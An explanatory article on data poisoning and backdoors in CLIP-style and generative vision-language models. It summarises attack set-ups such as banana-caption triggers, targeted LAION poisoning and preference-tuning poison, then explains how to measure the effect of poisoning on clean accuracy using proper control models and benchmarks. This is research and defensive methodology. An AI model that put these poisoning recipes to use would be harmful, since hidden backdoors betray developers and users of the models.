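# How Training-Data Poisoning Affects the Clean Accuracy of Vision-Language Models

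## Data poisoning, CLIP and clean accuracy

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker who can alter or add training examples plants a few that teach a wrong response, and the trained model then misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. Vision-language models, which link pictures with text, are an obvious target because developers train them on huge collections of captioned images from the public web that nobody has looked through. Papers on these attacks usually report that the attack succeeds and that the poisoned model does about as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary pictures. Judging the second finding requires knowing roughly how these models learn and how researchers score them.

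### How a contrastive model learns

OpenAI's CLIP set the pattern for later vision-language models. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. CLIP is a contrastive model that maps images and texts into one space, where matching pairs lie close together.

CLIP has two parts that train together. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. The training code scales each embedding to a vector of length 1. The similarity of a picture and a caption is the inner product of their embeddings (the sum of the products of matching entries), which for vectors of length 1 equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point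 the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training proceeds in batches of N image-caption pairs. There are N × N ways to put one of the images with one of the captions. N of these pairings are real, the other N² − N are wrong, and the encoders have to learn which are which. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involves a little over a billion pairings (arithmetic). The contrastive loss is the penalty that training tries to lower. In a notation slightly simplified from Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, a study of how to remove backdoors from such models, it is

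$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

Here $I_j$ is the embedding of the j-th image in the batch, $T_k$ is the embedding of the k-th caption, and $\langle I_j,T_k\rangle$ is their similarity. The exponential function, exp, turns every similarity into a positive number. The temperature τ, which the model learns during training, sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The first sum has one term per image, and the fraction in each term is the share of the total over all N captions that comes from the image's own caption. The logarithm of that share is zero when the share is 1 and becomes more negative as the share shrinks. The second sum does the same for each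 caption over all N images. The factor in front averages the 2N terms and flips the sign, so that a worse match means a higher loss.

Suppose a batch has two image-caption pairs and the temperature is 0.1. If the first image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, its own caption gets a share of 0.88 and the image adds 0.13 to the loss before averaging. If both similarities are 0.2, the share is 0.5 and the image adds 0.69. Training adjusts both encoders to move from the second case to the first.

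CLIP's loss does not distinguish honest pairs from planted ones. It treats an image and a caption as a match if they appear together in the training data, which is also true of a planted pair. Later contrastive models changed the loss but still have this limitation. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of Google DeepMind encoders whose main loss classifies each image-caption pairing in the batch separately as a match or not, whereas CLIP's loss compares the captions in the batch against one another. The correct label still comes from the text that accompanied the image on the web.

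### Zero-shot classification

CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and Radford and colleagues use this to classify pictures. They write a short description for each class, by default "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and the text encoder turns each description into an embedding. The picture gets the label whose description has the embedding closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on labelled examples from the classification test.

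Suppose the picture shows a tench, a freshwater fish, and the test has three classes. The similarities below are invented. The shares are computed from them as in the loss, at a temperature of 0.01, the lowest Radford and colleagues allowed.

| Class description | Similarity to the image | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a tench. | 0.27 | 88.0% |
| A photo of a banana. | 0.25 | 11.9% |
| A photo of a crane. | 0.20 | 0.1% |

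The model answers "tench", and the test counts this as correct regardless of the margin over "banana". If poisoned training had lowered the first similarity from 0.27 to 0.26, the share would have dropped to 73%, but the label would have stayed the same. Accuracy changes only when the model assigns a different label to some picture.

Clean accuracy is a model's score on ordinary test inputs, which contain no pattern planted by an attacker. The usual test for contrastive models is zero-shot classification on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 classes. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on this test.

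A generative vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, a small connecting network converts these to the format of word embeddings, and a language model reads them along with the prompt. Generative models can share parts with CLIP-style models. For example, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the image encoder of Qwen3-VL, a generative model, is initialized from the published weights of SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model.

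### Three kinds of poisoning

Poisoning attacks have different goals and therefore different effects on how a model handles clean inputs. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies them by the attacker's objective.

Availability poisoning aims to lower a model's general performance on clean inputs. In an early example given by NIST, researchers added messages to a spam filter's training data that were labeled "spam" but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. Such attacks tend to need a lot of poisoned data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), which uses "availability poisoning" only for attacks that alter examples throughout the training set, puts the usual poison rate at 100%.

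Targeted poisoning makes a model err on a chosen image or concept and should leave its other predictions unchanged. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested this on an open version of CLIP. In their own copy of LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million captioned web images, they replaced 1,000 images and kept the captions. The trained model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. That picture carries no trigger, so strictly speaking it is a clean input. If it were one of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the error would lower clean accuracy by 0.002 percentage points (1/50,000).

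A backdoor is learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, points out that an attack therefore requires tampering with the training data and later adding the trigger to a test input. Bansal and colleagues added a trigger to 1,500 random images from Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, and replaced each image's caption with one about a banana. The model they trained on the mix of poisoned and clean data labelled about 99% of ImageNet's validation images "banana" when the trigger was added to them. Without the trigger, it labelled images much as a clean model does.

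Poisoning also changed where images with the trigger landed in the embedding space. In a clean model, a photograph and its copy with the trigger stayed close, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 over 500 ImageNet images. In the poisoned model, the average was about 0.19 (both figures are converted from reported distances). The copies with the trigger had moved away from their originals and formed their own cluster. The trigger therefore largely overrode the content of the picture, but only in images that contained it.

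### Poison rate and attack success rate

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered or added. It works out to 0.05% in the banana experiment and was 0.00025% in the LAION-400M experiment. Carlini and Terzis (2021) poisoned as few as three pairs in 3 million, or 0.0001%, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, the first study of poisoned CLIP-style training. Percentages this small can mislead, because the number of poisoned examples also depends on the size of the dataset. For example, 0.05% of CLIP's 400 million pairs would be 200,000 images.

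The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Bansal and colleagues exclude pictures that already belong to the target class, since correctly labeling a real banana with a trigger would otherwise count as a success when the target is "banana". In targeted poisoning, the attack on a single picture either succeeds or fails, so a rate only makes sense over several chosen pictures or several trained models.

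Attack success rate and clean accuracy come from separate tests, and neither can be inferred from the other. An attack could succeed every time without reducing clean accuracy, or fail completely and still reduce it slightly.

### Why the attacker wants clean accuracy to hold

An attacker who plants a backdoor or a targeted error needs other people to use the model. A developer who sees poor scores will look for the cause or pick another model, and the attack will never reach anyone. NIST notes that developers usually detect availability poisoning when they monitor standard measures such as accuracy, because it degrades them so heavily. An attacker with a narrower aim can avoid this detection. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, calls targeted attacks particularly insidious because the system appears to work for most users. A good score on a held-out test set is therefore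 no sign that a model is free of poison, since a competent attacker would try to produce one.

### Why web captions let poison in

These datasets are too large for anyone to read before training on them. LAION-5B contains 5.86 billion image-text pairs, and WebLI, on which Tschannen and colleagues trained SigLIP 2, has 10 billion images. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), LAION-5B's makers extracted the image links and the alternative text (the description that a page's author attaches to an image) from the code of archived web pages. Whoever writes a web page therefore writes its image captions, which supply a small part of the training signal.

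Many of these datasets are also lists of links, and a link may lead to a different picture by the time someone downloads the images for training. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues drew attention to this problem and warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six then adopted the integrity checks they recommended. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US research programme on hidden backdoors, describes the poisoning of web-scale training sets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

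Poisoning is feasible, but that does not mean it is common. Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already exploited the gap and found none. The real incidents that NIST lists involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-classification service, all of which kept learning from what users sent them. Some developers have also moved away from raw captions. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team had a model write fuller descriptions of the web images. This presumably weakens attacks that work through the caption, but the rewriting model also receives the original text, so some of the poison could get through.

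### The question about clean accuracy

A poisoning attack may affect ordinary inputs in ways the attacker did not intend. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) distinguishes target damage, on the inputs under attack, from collateral damage, on inputs where the attacker wants performance to stay the same. For a backdoor, clean accuracy measures only collateral damage, because the test images carry no trigger. When targeted poisoning attacks a whole concept, clean accuracy reflects both kinds of damage, because the clean test also includes ordinary images of that concept.

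Bansal and colleagues call a backdoor stealthy if the poisoned model "performs well" on benign test samples, but a model can meet that definition and still be less accurate than it would have been without the poison. One of their models, poisoned to label images containing a small patch as bananas, had a clean accuracy of 19.06% on ImageNet, against 76.2% for OpenAI's best CLIP. OpenAI used more than a hundred times as many image-text pairs and a much larger network, so the comparison doesn't show whether the poison lowered accuracy slightly or not at all.

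Measuring the side effect of poisoning on clean accuracy requires a second score from a clean control, a model trained by the same recipe on the same data without the poison. The side effect is the difference in clean accuracy between the two models. If the control scored 60.0% and the poisoned model 59.4% (invented numbers), the loss would be 0.6 points, whether or not 59.4% is a good score. Any claim that poisoning left clean accuracy intact therefore needs this comparison.

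## Choosing the model to compare with

As a formula, with both models scored on the same clean test, the side effect is

$$S = A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{poisoned}}$$

A positive S is the number of points the poisoned model lost, and a negative S means it scored higher than the control. The main difficulty is getting a proper control. It must share the poisoned model's data (apart from the poison), recipe, length of training and starting weights, the values of the network's adjustable numbers before training. Any mismatch affects S and can't be told apart from an effect of the poison.

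### How much a mismatch can cost

In *Perturb and Recover*, a study of how to repair backdoored CLIP models, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) give an idea of the sizes involved. They repaired one poisoned model five times with the method of Bansal and colleagues, which trains the model further on clean pairs with an extra term in the loss. Each run used 250,000 pairs, and the runs differed only in settings such as the number of epochs (full passes through the training data) and the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights).

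| Epochs | Learning rate | Batch size | Clean accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00001 | 256 | 55.5% |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 256 | 53.0% |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 256 | 49.8% |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 512 | 54.6% |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 256 | 49.7% |

All five runs began with the same poison in the model, yet their scores differ by up to 5.8 points. Doubling the number of epochs alone lowered the score by 3.3 points. Someone who trained the poisoned model for ten epochs and the control for five could therefore report that the poison lowered accuracy by about three points, even if it had no effect.

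The choice of training data matters about as much. Singh and colleagues also kept the training settings fixed and replaced 250,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions with the same number of pairs containing computer-generated images. ImageNet accuracy was 50.0% with the generated images and 54.4% with the real ones. On a test of finding an image's caption among thousands, the score was higher with the generated images, at 71.0% against 69.5%. A control trained on different data can therefore hide a loss on one test and exaggerate it on another.

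Starting weights make the largest difference. The models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch scored about 19%, while OpenAI's released model, which also uses a ResNet-50 image encoder, scored 59.6%.

### Training from scratch

If the attacker poisons the original training set, the control is a second model trained from scratch on the unpoisoned set. Both models should start from the same random weights and train on the data in the same order, although their weights will diverge after the first poisoned batch.

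Training this control takes as much compute as training the poisoned model, but one control can be used for several attacks. Bansal and colleagues trained four models on Conceptual Captions for 64 epochs each, using 1,500 poisoned examples from a different attack for each model. The four scored 19.06%, 18.33%, 18.83% and 19.33%. A single clean run would have given all four a control, but the accuracy tables don't include one. In a footnote, the paper compares the scores to those of other CLIP models trained on the same dataset with open_clip, an open-source version of the training code, and describes them as similar. This is decent evidence that the training worked, but it can't show whether poisoning changed accuracy by one point, because the outside runs had their own settings and the four poisoned models differ from one another by up to a point.

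Carlini and Terzis made a similar check. Their training code exceeded the accuracy that OpenAI had reported for Conceptual Captions, which they took as confirmation of the set-up. They also state that none of their poisoned models had statistically significantly lower zero-shot accuracy. Only the second statement concerns the side effect, because a recipe could beat a published score by two points and still lose one point to the poison.

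### Further training of a released checkpoint

Training CLIP from scratch takes a lot of compute, so many experiments instead take a released checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model's weights, and train it further on a smaller dataset that contains the poison. The right control is the same checkpoint after the same extra training without the poison. The original checkpoint's accuracy is already known, but comparing the poisoned model with it would mix the effect of the poison with that of the extra training, which changes accuracy even when every example is clean.

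Bansal and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They started with OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, which had been trained on 400 million pairs and scored 59.6% on ImageNet. They trained it for five more epochs on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, with an initial learning rate of 0.000001. They had poisoned 1,500 of these pairs (0.3%) with banana captions, as before, and used a small patch of noise as the trigger. After this training, the attack success rate was 94.6% and clean accuracy was 58.4%.

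The paper describes this as an attack "without reducing the zero-shot accuracy on the benign examples". Its table shows a drop of 1.2 points, a net loss of 600 correct answers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (arithmetic). Whether that exceeds chance is a separate question. Even if it does, the drop has two parts:

$$A_{\text{start}} - A_{\text{poisoned}} = (A_{\text{start}} - A_{\text{control}}) + (A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{poisoned}})$$

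The first bracket is the loss from the extra training, and the second is the side effect of the poison. They sum to 1.2 points, but splitting that total requires the accuracy of a control model tuned on the same pairs without the poison. Neither the paper's table nor its appendices report one, so the table below uses invented control scores.

| Control's accuracy, if it had been | Loss from extra training | Side effect of the poison |
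|---|---|---|
| 60.0% | −0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 59.6% | 0 points | 1.2 points |
| 59.0% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 58.4% | 1.2 points | 0 points |
| 58.0% | 1.6 points | −0.4 points |

All five rows fit the published figures. The side effect could even be larger than 1.2 points, since the clean training might have improved the model and the poison might have cancelled the gain. The missing run would have needed only the same checkpoint, the same 500,000 pairs with the 1,500 altered ones restored, and the same five epochs.

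Bansal and colleagues then repaired the poisoned model by training it on 250,000 clean pairs. This cut the attack success rate to 17% and lowered clean accuracy again, by 1.4 points to 57%. Clean accuracy therefore fell slightly more in this round than in the poisoned one. However, the repair used a different loss, so it can't serve as the control.

### What clean fine-tuning does to CLIP

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further after it is finished, often makes it worse at things the new data doesn't cover. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Don't Stop Learning* (2022) documented it in CLIP, for both zero-shot classification and matching images with texts. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) compared six fine-tuning methods on ten classification tasks. With most methods, the model became excellent at the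 new task but significantly worse at recognising concepts outside it. *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same pattern for a larger CLIP model, which reached nearly 99% accuracy on most of the datasets it was tuned on but became less accurate on others.

Those experiments mostly tuned CLIP to sort images into a fixed set of classes. Poisoning experiments usually tune it on captions, which resemble its original training data more closely, but it still loses zero-shot accuracy. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024), tuning CLIP on the ordinary captions of COCO, a standard set of photographs, made it better at searching for images and captions but worse at zero-shot classification. In *CLIP-FMoE* (2026), plain fine-tuning on ShareGPT4V, a collection of images with long captions, lowered CLIP's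 average zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4%. The paper's proposed method kept the loss below 1% on the same data, so forgetting also depends on the training method.

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a backdoor that survives repair, reports the closest match to the checkpoint experiment. Fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP on 100,000 clean pairs from Conceptual Captions lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 59.69% to 55.38%. This 4.3-point loss from clean data alone is more than three times the total drop that Bansal and colleagues saw.

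The clean run used a fifth as much data yet lost far more accuracy, so its settings were probably harsher. The three-point gap between the runs therefore doesn't show that the poison improved accuracy. Liang and colleagues also repeated the poisoned set-up with 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and the same low learning rate, but for ten epochs. Their seven poisoned models scored between 57.98% and 59.56%. The best of these, whose trigger was faint noise blended over the whole image, ended only 0.13 points below the original checkpoint. Fine-tuning this gently may therefore reduce accuracy very little, in which case the poison would account for more of the 1.2-point loss. The paper's evidence is mixed, and a proper control would have settled how much of the loss the poison caused.

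Some comparisons are possible without a model fine-tuned on clean data. If the seven models differed only in their poison, the unknown loss from fine-tuning is the same for all of them and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The model with the patch trigger scored 58.69%, which is 0.87 points below the model with blended noise. Under that assumption, the gap must come from the choice of poison or from chance. We can rank the attacks by these differences, but we can't tell how much each one changed clean accuracy.

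Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned the seven poisoned models on the 100,000 clean pairs. The accuracy of these models ended at 53.07% to 55.00%, below the 55.38% of the model that had never trained on poisoned data. That model had the same fine-tuning, but it had not gone through the ten earlier epochs on 500,000 pairs that the poisoned models had. An unknown share of the gaps, which range from 0.4 to 2.3 points, therefore again comes from the extra training.

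Training recipes also vary between papers, so borrowing a control from one of them is risky. Singh and colleagues poisoned the same OpenAI checkpoint with 2,000 altered pairs out of 400,000 (0.5%), using a peak learning rate ten times that of Bansal and colleagues. Seven of their poisoned models scored between 56.9% and 57.7%, roughly two to three points below the checkpoint. The larger drop could come from the higher learning rate, the higher poison rate, or both.

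### Instruction and preference tuning

Developers usually finish training a generative vision-language model in stages. Instruction tuning trains it on prompts about images paired with good answers. Preference tuning shows it two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely. An attacker can poison either stage. The control is a copy of the model from just before the poisoned stage, put through the same stage with the same examples but without the poison. If developers keep parts of the network fixed during tuning, those parts must also stay fixed in the control.

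Comparing with the untuned model is also misleading for instruction tuning, but here it often hides the harm from poisoning instead of exaggerating it. Fine-tuning CLIP on captions tends to lower its ImageNet score, whereas instruction tuning is meant to improve a model's answers. Suppose a model scores 70% before tuning, 75% after clean tuning and 73% after poisoned tuning (invented numbers). The poisoned model scores 3 points higher than the untuned model, even though poisoning lowered its score by 2 points compared with clean tuning.

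Preference data can complicate the comparison further, because some of it may come from the model itself. In *DPOison-VL*, an attack on preference tuning, Jian and Yang (2026) had each model write five descriptions of an image, and a separate scoring model picked the best and the worst as a training pair. If the experimenter repeated this sampling for the control, the poisoned model and the control would train on different clean examples, so the experimenter has to save the sampled answers and use them for both.

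### Replaced and added examples

An attacker can alter existing training examples or add new ones, and the choice affects what data the control model should be trained on.

Bansal and colleagues altered existing pairs, so the poisoned set was the same size as the original. The control is then a model trained on the original set, and training both models for the same number of epochs gives them the same number of steps. The side effect includes both the harm from the poison and the loss of the clean examples it replaced. Losing 1,500 random pairs out of 500,000 should hardly matter, but the loss could matter more when the altered pairs all show the same thing. In one of their attacks on Conceptual Captions, the trigger was added only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas, and the captions were left unchanged. The control was therefore trained on 1,500 more untouched images with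 banana captions than the poisoned model was, which could affect its accuracy on that class. An experimenter can separate the two causes by training another control on the original set with the affected pairs removed.

When the attacker adds examples, the poisoned training set is larger than the clean one, so the poisoned model gets more training over the same number of epochs. Jian and Yang add their poison to 12,283 clean preference pairs. At a poison rate of 5%, which they count relative to the clean set, they add about 614 pairs. Over two epochs in batches of 64, these figures work out to roughly 403 training steps for the poisoned model and 384 for a model trained on the clean pairs alone. The extra examples may also teach the poisoned model something useful about the test.

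Comparing the poisoned model with a control trained without the added examples measures the total effect of the attacker's contribution, including any benefit from extra data. A developer needs this figure to decide whether accepting the contribution changed the model's performance. To isolate the effect of the malicious part, the experimenter needs a second control trained with the same number of harmless extra examples. For a caption attack, these would be the same images without the trigger and with their true captions. For an attack that hides small changes in the pixels, they would be the same images with random changes of the same size.

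The second control is hardly necessary when only three of 3 million pairs are poisoned. It becomes necessary when the added pairs are a noticeable share of the data or resemble the test images, as in Jian and Yang's test of a model on the colour of blue cars. Clean accuracy in that test was 90.0% after training on the clean pairs alone, 97.5% with randomly perturbed extra pairs and 97.8% with the poison. The poison seems to have improved the model by 7.8 points compared with the first control, but by only 0.3 points compared with the second.

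## Measuring clean accuracy on contrastive models

Once the evaluator has a control, they have to choose which tests to run on both models. One test is rarely enough, because people use CLIP-style models for several tasks, and a model can get worse at one without scoring lower on the others. ImageNet comes first because nearly every paper reports it.

### Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet

Evaluators usually describe each class with several templates, such as "a photo of a ...", and average the text embeddings into one vector per class. The image still gets the label of the closest vector. The formula on the left below is roughly the rule that Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) give in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*. The formula on the right is the accuracy on n test images.

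$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\Big(f(x),\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} g(t(c))\Big)\qquad\qquad A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_i)=y_i]$$

f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder, T is the set of templates, and t(c) is a template filled with the name of class c. The bracket equals 1 when the predicted label matches the true label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. The same rule works for SigLIP models because their match score also increases with cosine similarity.

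This test can reveal damage to either encoder, or to the alignment between them, if the damage is large enough to change the predicted labels. It misses damage that affects only concepts outside the 1,000 classes or details a class name can't express, such as who is doing what to whom. A large loss in a few classes barely changes the average, so per-class scores are needed to detect it.

Prompt wording changes the score by several points. Volkov and colleagues tried different templates on a large SigLIP 2 model and an OpenCLIP model, with the same class names.

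| Template | SigLIP 2 on ImageNet | Lead over OpenCLIP, in points |
|---|---|---|
| itap of a ... (short for "I took a picture") | 84.53% | +0.58 |
| a bad photo of the ... | 83.97% | +0.70 |
| the class name alone | 83.38% | +0.34 |
| a photo of the large ... | 82.32% | −0.84 |
| a ... in a video game | 80.01% | −2.71 |
| average of seven templates | 85.03% | +0.49 |

For measuring a side effect, the last column matters more than the middle one. The choice of template doesn't cancel out when one model's accuracy is subtracted from the other's, and SigLIP 2 leads or trails depending on the wording. A poisoned model and its control are far more alike than these two models, so the difference between them should depend less on the template. But that difference may be under a percentage point, and an evaluator who tries several templates could find one that makes it disappear.

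Class names also affect measured accuracy. With no template, Volkov and colleagues got 81.08% using the names from WordNet, the dictionary ImageNet's classes come from, and 83.48% using the names OpenAI wrote for CLIP.

Smaller models can be far more sensitive to prompt wording. In *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026), Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues found that changing the prompt template raised their own model's average accuracy over three datasets (food, birds and flowers) from 3.26% to 42.11%. *DEFTS* (2026) suggests why wording can have this effect. Better templates steadily raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but had much less effect on how well the space spanned by the text embeddings separates the classes. A low zero-shot score may therefore come from slightly misplaced class vectors, even if the model tells the classes apart well enough.

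The evaluator should use the same templates and class names for both models and fix them before scoring either one. Poisoned captions can also overlap with the test prompts. Singh and colleagues drew the false captions for their poisoned images from the 80 templates commonly used for zero-shot tests, so the poison trained the text encoder on nearly the same strings that later define the class "banana". Rerunning the test with differently worded prompts would show whether a change in that class's accuracy depends on those strings.

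Image preparation can also change scores. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) could not reproduce some of OpenAI's CLIP results, partly because two software libraries resize images slightly differently, which changed the results substantially on some datasets. *MoE-ViE* (2026) reports the better of two scores, one with images cropped to their centre and one without. That may be fair when ranking unrelated models, but when measuring how poisoning affects clean accuracy, it could mean that the poisoned model and the control are scored on differently prepared images.

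Problems with ImageNet's labels also limit what clean accuracy can show. Volkov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels have some problem. In the class "polecat", only 32% of the images are correctly labelled, and the template "a origami ..." scored 84% on this class, compared with 52% for the next best template, although the class contains no origami. A change in accuracy on such a class is therefore weak evidence of whether the model still recognises polecats. Volkov and colleagues also scored models on a cleaner subset with about 73% of the images. Scores are higher on this subset, partly because its images are easier, so both models have to be scored on the same version.

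### Shifted versions of ImageNet

Shifted test sets keep some or all of ImageNet's classes but use different images. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected using the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of the objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. *ProCLIP* (2025) uses these three along with ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, and ImageNet-O, whose images belong to none of the standard classes.

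The same procedure and formula apply to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with a shorter class list for sets that cover fewer classes. These sets are worth testing because Carlini and Terzis name robustness to the kinds of image changes they test as one of the main benefits of training on web captions. Poisoning could reduce that robustness without affecting accuracy on ordinary photographs.

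Nearly every model scores lower on sketches than on photographs, so the relevant measure is again the gap between the poisoned model and its control. In an invented example, the control scores 60.0% on ImageNet and 35.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, while the poisoned model scores 59.8% and 33.5%. The side effect is 0.2 points on photographs and 1.5 on sketches, so the poison reduced the model's robustness somewhat, which would be hard to detect from ImageNet accuracy alone. Shifted sets still can't measure damage to concepts outside ImageNet's classes.

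### Other classification sets

To cover a wider range of concepts, evaluators use smaller datasets of pets, cars, textures, satellite images and so on. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) follows what it calls the standard CLIP benchmark suite, a collection of open evaluation code. *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (2025) uses the same code and releases its own prompts, which other groups need to repeat the test. *ProCLIP* and *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) each use 11 classification datasets, and Mahmood and colleagues use 16. Papers on backdoors tend to use fewer tests. Singh and colleagues, for instance, report results on ImageNet and one retrieval test.

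Some of these sets have many more images of one class than of another, so evaluators often use the mean accuracy per class:

$$A_{\text{class}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{correct answers in class } c}{\text{images in class } c}$$

Mean per-class accuracy gives each of the C classes equal weight, so a model that gave every image the same label would score 1/C. On an imbalanced dataset, plain accuracy could make that model look better than it is.

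The main risk in using a suite of datasets is that some may be too hard for both the clean and the poisoned model. If the clean model scores at chance, a poisoned copy will match it however much damage the poison did. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) provides a clear example. It proposes RoCLIP, a way of training CLIP that resists poison, and evaluates both RoCLIP and plain CLIP on ten datasets. Both models learned from only a million image-text pairs. The chance levels below are 100% divided by the number of classes.

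| Test set | Classes | Chance | Plain CLIP, zero-shot | RoCLIP, zero-shot | Plain CLIP above chance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft types | 100 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.11% | −0.2 |
| Flowers | 102 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.83% | 0.0 |
| Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.72% | 0.3 |
| Pets | 37 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 3.68% | 0.7 |
| Textures | 47 | 2.1% | 3.7% | 3.56% | 1.6 |
| Food | 101 | 1.0% | 7.1% | 6.34% | 6.1 |
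| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 1.0% | 7.3% | 9.52% | 6.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 6.63% | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 30.14% | 24.9 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 102 | 1.0% | 34.9% | 30.38% | 33.9 |

On the first five sets, plain CLIP scores less than two points above chance, so RoCLIP's similar scores there are no evidence that it preserved accuracy. Including those sets also makes the average gap smaller. RoCLIP scores 1.1 points below plain CLIP over all ten sets, but 2.2 points below over the five where accuracy had room to fall, and on ImageNet it loses almost a third of plain CLIP's accuracy (calculated). Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman call the zero-shot performance similar. They were comparing a defence with ordinary training, so poisoning did not cause this gap, but the same averaging would hide a drop that poisoning did cause.

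Chance-level scores also affect later evaluations. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) drops nine datasets from its zero-shot suite because earlier work had found scores on them no better than random guessing. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, two modified CLIP models average 1.8% and 1.9% over the 11 datasets, roughly what guessing would give.

Scores near 100% can fall, but they still hide damage because most of the questions are so easy that a somewhat worse model would also answer them correctly. Mahmood and colleagues' model scored 96.56% on STL-10, a set of ten everyday categories, and 4.33% on aircraft types. Neither test is well suited to detecting a small loss. An evaluator should therefore score the control first and keep the datasets where its accuracy is well above chance and well below 100%. The evaluator should choose them before seeing the poisoned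 model's scores, so that those scores can't influence the choice.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that the evaluator trains on a frozen model's image embeddings. The evaluator takes labelled training images and finds the weights W and offsets b that minimise

$$-\sum_{i}\log \operatorname{softmax}\big(W f(x_i)+b\big)_{y_i}$$

where softmax turns the scores for all the classes into shares that sum to 1, and the subscript picks out the correct class. Accuracy on separate test images follows the earlier formula. Carlini and Terzis trained their probes on the embeddings of 50,000 random ImageNet training images.

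A fall in probe accuracy means the image encoder no longer separates the classes as well. The probe doesn't use the text encoder, so damage there doesn't affect its accuracy. Retraining the probe can also hide a shift between image and text embeddings. If poisoned training rotated every image embedding by a matrix $R$ and left the text embeddings in place, zero-shot accuracy could collapse because the image embeddings would no longer align with those of their descriptions. But a new probe would learn the weights $WR^{\top}$ in place of $W$, and since $WR^{\top}Rf(x)=Wf(x)$, it would give every image the same label as before. Real training won't produce a pure rotation, but retraining the probe can absorb part of any such shift.

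In the RoCLIP experiment, zero-shot and probe accuracy moved in opposite directions on the same images. On ImageNet, RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 3.0 points lower than plain CLIP's, but its probe accuracy was 1.9 points higher, at 24.09% against 22.2%. On CIFAR-10, it was 4.8 points lower zero-shot and 8.5 points higher by probe. An evaluator with only the probe results would have concluded that the model had improved. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) found a smaller difference between the measures after further training of a SigLIP model. The zero-shot average rose from 71.24% to 72.15%, while the probe average barely changed, from 70.87% to 70.88%.

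A probe can make a dataset useful for measuring clean accuracy when scores without one are near zero. Plain CLIP scored 3.4% on pets without a probe and 48.2% with one. On flowers, its score rose from 1.0% to 99.5%, but neither flowers test could have shown a modest loss because one score was too close to zero and the other too close to 100%. The 99.5% is also suspiciously high for a model that gets fewer than half the pets right, and I would want to see that evaluation repeated before relying on it.

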